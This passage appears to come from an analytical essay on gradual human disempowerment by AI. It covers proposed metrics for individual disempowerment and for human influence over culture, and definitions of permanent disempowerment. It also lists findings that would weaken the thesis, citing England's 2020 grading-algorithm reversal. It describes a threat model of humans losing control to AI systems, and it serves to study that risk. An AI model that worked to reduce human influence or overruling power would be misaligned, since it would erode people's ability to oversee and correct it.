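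The study measures the disempowerment of individuals, which is different from society's loss of control. Someone who sends a partner a message written by a chatbot may still have a job and a vote, and people who never ask a chatbot for advice could lose their influence because their employers and government no longer need them.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a formula for the individual kind:

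disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what they can expect after relying on the adviser

Both amounts are measured by the goals the person had at the start. If someone could have reached 70 alone and can expect only 60 with the adviser, the score is 10. The paper leaves changes in the person's goals to future research, so its model does not cover reverse adaptation.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture. It combines how much of culture people produce, how much they select for others to see, how much of their social time they spend with other people, and how varied AI-made culture is. A selection counts as human only if somebody has the authority to overrule the algorithm and does so at more than a minimum rate. This sensibly excludes managers who approve everything, but staff could exceed the minimum by overruling good recommendations,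 which is the kind of problem Christiano expected measurement to cause.

Gradual disempowerment is still a vague concept. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define it and suggests studies that follow the same institutions over time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful starting point, defining people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Dependence alone does not meet this definition, since people depend on power stations but can still vote to replace them.

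Economic growth would not count against the thesis, because Kulveit and colleagues expect the economy to flourish while people lose influence over it. Contentment would not count against it either, since people might be comfortable and well entertained. If no other evidence could count, their argument would be untestable. But it also has consequences that researchers could check, and at least three findings would weaken it:

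- Wages shrink to a small part of a country's income and taxes, but for decades its government responds to ordinary voters as much as before.
- Institutions that have handed decisions to AI take them back when people object, and this doesn't become rarer or more expensive as AI improves.
- Companies and countries that keep people in charge do as well as those that don't.

The first finding will take time, but researchers could start collecting evidence on the second now. In August 2020, after the pandemic forced England to cancel school exams, the government used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers had predicted. It lowered nearly 40% of them, and students protested. Within days the government dropped the algorithm and gave students the teachers' grades. It could do so because teachers still knew their pupils' work well enough to grade it.
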